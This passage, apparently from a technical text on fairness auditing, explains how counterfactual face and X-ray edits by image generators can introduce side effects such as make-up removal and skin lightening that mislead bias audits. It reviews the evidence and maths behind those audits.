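Rebalancing means resampling the pictures so that digit and colour are no longer correlated. It cannot add combinations that are missing from the data, which is why the 1% of randomly coloured digits helped so much. Face datasets also have very few examples of some combinations, such as women with beards.

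*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when an earlier method made women look older, it also put dark patches on some of their chins, because age and beards are correlated among the men in the data.

Strengthening an edit can also increase unintended changes to other attributes. In diffusion models, a guidance setting controls how closely the image matches the request. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that when one guidance strength applied to every attribute, editing a medical finding in a chest X-ray also shifted the patient's race and sex, as measured from the image. Guiding the attributes separately reduced those shifts. An audit that edits race could similarly alter the medical finding.

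A generator may also have biases that its training data do not. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on CelebA, the celebrity photographs used in many of the audits described so far. They then used one classifier to compare how often each attribute appeared in 10,000 generated faces and in real ones. For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses and the "male" label, the average difference was only 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that vary by degree, such as heavy make-up and youth, it was at least 3.25 points. Many faces lie close to the classifier's threshold for heavy make-up, so a slight change in the images changes many of their labels.

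These shifts are small, but they describe newly generated faces rather than edited ones. A generator could produce exactly the right share of faces with make-up and still remove the make-up whenever it edits a woman's face to look like a man's.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) measured side effects in six programs that edit faces on written instructions. Each program received series of four instructions about hair, accessories or pose. The programs made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Several changed the hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the hairstyle. Almost all made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men and to older people, although the dataset with skin-tone labels included only 16 dark-skinned men. The count covers hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so it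 misses changes in skin tone.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing programs changed skin tone. They gave three programs 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a chief executive or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin or gender. According to two vision-language models, the programs lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, and 44% for white people. Human raters who scored a sample of the same pictures on the study's five-point scale saw about a third as much lightening as the models did, but also found significant differences by race.

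Like edits that are stronger for some groups, these uneven side effects can look like discrimination by the classifier.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Monteiro and colleagues proposed three checks for cases where the correct edited picture is unknown. The generator produces the picture f(x, a, a*), where x is the original photograph, a is the attribute's current value, and a* is the requested value. The function d is a distance between pictures.

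- **Composition:** requesting no change should leave the photograph as it was, so d(x, f(x, a, a)) should be zero.
- **Effectiveness:** the edited picture should have the requested value, a*.
- **Reversibility:** changing the attribute and then changing it back should restore the photograph, so d(x, f(f(x, a, a*), a*, a)) should be zero.

A generator that always returns the original photograph has perfect composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, so passing these two checks means little unless the generator is also effective. Improving effectiveness can also worsen composition. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles with a generator that stores each face in 42 latent variables. When they took all 42 from the original photograph, requesting no change left the picture almost the same (a distance of 3.7), but the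 smile edits often failed. When they took only eight, more of the smile edits worked, but the distance rose to 20.9.

Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to measure without bias, according to *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), because the auditor needs a reliable way to recognise the attribute. In practice, the auditor uses another classifier, which may have learned the same correlations as the generator. In the digit experiment, classifiers trained on independently coloured digits recognised 99.2% of test digits, and those trained on the correlated data recognised 90.7%. Monteiro and colleagues still got nearly the same ranking of generators with the weaker classifiers. Such a check can therefore help an auditor choose a generator, but is less reliable as proof that the edits worked.

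*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator on CelebA: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical VAE, which works at several levels of detail, and a GAN. The first two are autoencoders, like those that rebuild table rows. The table shows effectiveness as an F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms; a perfect score is 1. The last column shows how much the picture changed when the researchers requested no change, on a scale designed to match human judgments of similarity.

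| Generator | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Change when none requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.282 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.122 |
| GAN | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.276 |

The GAN was best at changing gender, but it also noticeably altered other facial features and the background because it has to rebuild the whole picture from the latent code, whereas the two VAEs adjust the original pixels. Beard edits mostly failed with all three generators. An auditor who overlooked this might wrongly conclude from the unchanged labels that the audited classifier ignores beards. The baldness scores partly reflect errors by the classifier used to check the edits, which was trained on few images of bald people.

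Melistas and colleagues left out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone. For example, once a generator has made someone bald, the picture no longer shows what hair to restore. Their pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and the hierarchical VAE failed at 256 pixels.

A generator can pass all three checks and still mislead an auditor. Suppose it adds earrings whenever it turns a man into a woman and removes them when it reverses the edit. It returns the photograph unchanged when the auditor requests no edit, it restores the original after a round trip, and a gender classifier labels every edited image as intended. Formally, it behaves like a correct causal model of a world in which sex determines who wears earrings. The auditor would find the problem only by thinking to check for earrings.

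### Edited celebrities and the make-up problem

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024) combined diffusion edits with human checks. It used InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. This produced 720 pairs from CelebA for testing classifiers that predict blond hair, and 632 from LFW for testing classifiers that predict smiling. Both sets were balanced by sex and by label.

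Five annotators judged whether each edit was correct. To write the annotators' guide, the researchers had GPT-4o list 20 masculine and feminine features, then chose nine with advice from fairness experts: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. A correct edit had to change some of these and keep the rest of the face consistent with the original.

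Most of the women in both collections wear make-up, and InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it when making a face more masculine. The researchers added make-up to the guide as a tenth feature, although it is not a sex characteristic, to avoid losing pairs only because the edit removed make-up. When a label changes after an edit to a woman's face, the missing make-up alone may therefore be the cause. Denton and colleagues had already found that make-up edits alone could flip a smile classifier's label.

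The researchers kept a pair if at least three of the five annotators called it correct. That left 230 of the 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of the 632 LFW pairs, which became the datasets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Five other people then checked these pairs while viewing the original labels. By majority vote, the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6% of the LFW-CF pairs. Three other traits (blond hair, grey hair and smiling) had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 93.8% of the LFW-CF pairs.

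Those averages cannot rule out that the classifiers' label changes were correct, because the edits may have altered the traits being predicted. If hair colour never changed in LFW-CF, an average of 93.8% would mean that the edit altered the smile in about 19% of pairs. An ordinary smile classifier changed its label on 18% of pairs. In CelebA-CF, the edit could have altered blond hair in up to 12% of pairs, and an ordinary blond-hair classifier changed its label on 10%. The edits probably altered these traits much less often than that, but a separate figure for the trait each classifier predicts would settle the question.

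### What filtering does to the sample

The annotators rejected 57% of the edits to CelebA photos of women and 80% of the edits to photos of men. Since half the original photos were of women, about two thirds of the remaining pairs start from a photo of a woman. This skews the overall rate of label changes if the classifier responds differently to the two kinds of edit. For example, if its label changes for 5% of women and 15% of men, the rate would be 10% in a balanced sample but about 8% in the filtered one.

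For LFW, the researchers report rejection rates of 70% for women and 69% for men. Those rates would have left about 190 pairs, not 144, so some of the published figures must be wrong.

Weighting the results can correct the balance between women and men, but it cannot restore the kinds of people whose edits failed. The remaining pairs probably overrepresent people whose hair and clothes look plausible on either sex. If a classifier relies on sex mainly in images of people with full beards, and edits to bearded men usually fail, the filtered sample will understate that reliance. Auditors should report rejection rates for each group and hide the classifier's labels from annotators, who might otherwise be stricter with pairs whose label changed.

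### Fewer label changes, but no smaller error gap

The Seoul researchers examined whether a classifier that gives both pictures in a pair the same label also makes errors equally often for women and men. They measured the share of pairs whose label changed and the error gap on the unedited test photographs. The error gap, which comes from equalized odds, is the largest difference between women and men in how often people with the same true label get a particular prediction.

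| Training method | Labels changed, CelebA-CF | Error gap, CelebA | Labels changed, LFW-CF | Error gap, LFW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Add edited copies to the training data | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Penalise different outputs within a pair | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Copy an ordinary classifier's average output for each pair | 4.4% | 13.2 | 7.9% | 1.9 |

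Penalising different outputs cut label changes on CelebA-CF by three quarters, but the error gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. The increases on both datasets are within the variation between training runs, so the safe conclusion is that the gap did not shrink.

Training methods that target the error gap directly did not reliably reduce label changes either. On CelebA-CF, five such methods reduced the rate of label changes to between 4.6% and 9.1%, but on LFW-CF it stayed between 15.8% and 18.7%.

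### Why hair length can keep the gap open

The researchers explain the result with a theorem about attributes that are correlated with the edited features but not caused by them. Their example is hair length. Women in CelebA usually have longer hair than men, but a jawline or a beard does not determine hair length. A correct edit therefore changes the jaw and leaves hair length unchanged.

Let A be the person's apparent sex, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction. Let X_Y be the parts of the picture that show the true label, and X_G the parts that show hair length. If a classifier's label never depends on the features that the edit changes, then

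|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|

The sum is over X_Y, and the maximum is over all pairs of hair lengths, X_G and X_G′. The left side is the gap between women and men with the same true label. The right side is the largest change in the prediction that changing only hair length could cause, averaged over the pictures. If the classifier ignores hair length, the right side is zero and so is the gap.

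Suppose that, among people who are not blond, a classifier wrongly labels 30% of those with long hair and 10% of those with short hair as blond, regardless of sex. In this group, 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. The error rate is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% for women and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% for men. The gap is 14 points, even though editing the jaw, brow and beard never changes a label.

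The theorem gives only an upper limit, 20 points in this example. If women and men had long hair equally often, the gap would be zero even though the classifier would still rely on hair length.

To test the explanation, the researchers painted longer or shorter hair onto 160 CelebA photographs and had a diffusion model redraw the painted areas. The ordinary classifier's label changed in 15.3% of cases, compared with 20.4% after training that penalised different outputs within a pair. Perhaps a classifier that can no longer use a person's jaw or make-up relies more on their hair.

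This part of the evidence is weak because the difference amounts to about eight photographs, and longer hair also shows more of its colour, which a blond-hair classifier should take into account. A better-controlled experiment used photographs of objects and animals, with random noise standing in for sex and a contrast effect for hair length, so the researchers knew exactly what each edit had changed. Penalising the classifier for giving different outputs for an image and its edited version reduced label changes from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the error gap stayed about as large or grew (27.5 points before, 33.2 after).

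The last training method in the table also reduces reliance on hair length. It trains a new classifier to reproduce an ordinary classifier's output, averaged over the two pictures in each pair. The new classifier's label changed in 10.9% of the hair edits, and its error gap was much smaller on both datasets. However, accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

Passing this kind of audit shows only that a classifier rarely responds to the features the edit changed. The classifier may still rely on sex through hair length, clothing or jewellery, just as the bank's revised formula relied on sex through employment gaps. If the auditor edits the hair as well as the face, the audit can detect reliance on hair, but a changed label doesn't show which of the two edits caused it. It is better to edit each feature separately and to compare error rates on unedited photographs.

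### What the remedies cost

People are the most direct check on an edit. The Seoul researchers spent only $360 on annotators, at $18 an hour. Vision-language models are cheaper but give higher ratings. For one of the three programs that Seo and colleagues tested, the models rated the success of the edits at 4.6 out of 5, while people rated it at 3.9. Annotators can miss anything their guide doesn't mention, and they cannot check edits to race in X-rays.

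Describing the person's skin, hair and facial features in the editing instructions also helps. Seo and colleagues did this for the program that changed people's apparent race most. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 5, they report that it reduced the change by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people. The reductions average 0.87 points over seven equally sized groups, but the program's average score was only 0.62 points above the minimum, so the reported reductions cannot describe all of its edits.

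An auditor should also check which side effects the editing instructions allow. Chen and colleagues found that editing a face changed the salaries that vision-language models recommended, but they let the editing program change hairstyles and accessories where necessary to make the face coherent. Hair may therefore explain part of the salary differences.

The auditor can remove the effect of redrawing by comparing the edited picture with a redrawn but unedited one, as Dash and colleagues did. This takes one more picture per person. In the hiring example, it would lower the apparent effect of sex from 0.12 to 0.09. Make-up would still account for most of the remaining 0.09, because the generator removes make-up only when it edits the person's sex.

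A second generator, ideally trained on different data, can help test whether an unintended change caused the shift in the classifier's score. If one generator removes make-up and the other keeps it, and the score falls equally with both, make-up is unlikely to be the cause. But generators can share a bias. All three programs that Seo and colleagues tested lightened most people's skin, so agreement among them would not rule out skin tone as the explanation.

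Auditors can also avoid generators. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses adversarial images as counterfactuals to reduce bias in image classifiers. An auditor could flip a separate gender classifier's prediction by adding the kind of faint noise that GRFT added to photographs. Apart from the noise, the hair, make-up and background stay the same, and there is no generator to add a correlated feature.

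Adding noise to an image can change a gender classifier's prediction while the person looks the same, so the noise may not represent gender. If the audited classifier's label also changes, the two networks may just respond similarly to certain pixel patterns. To check, the auditor can add equally strong noise that changes the prediction of an irrelevant attribute, such as whether the person is wearing a hat. If the hat noise flips as many labels as the gender noise, the gender noise is no evidence of reliance on gender. If the hat noise flips far fewer, the audited classifier probably shares some features with the gender classifier, but the auditor still needs a visible edit to find out which features.
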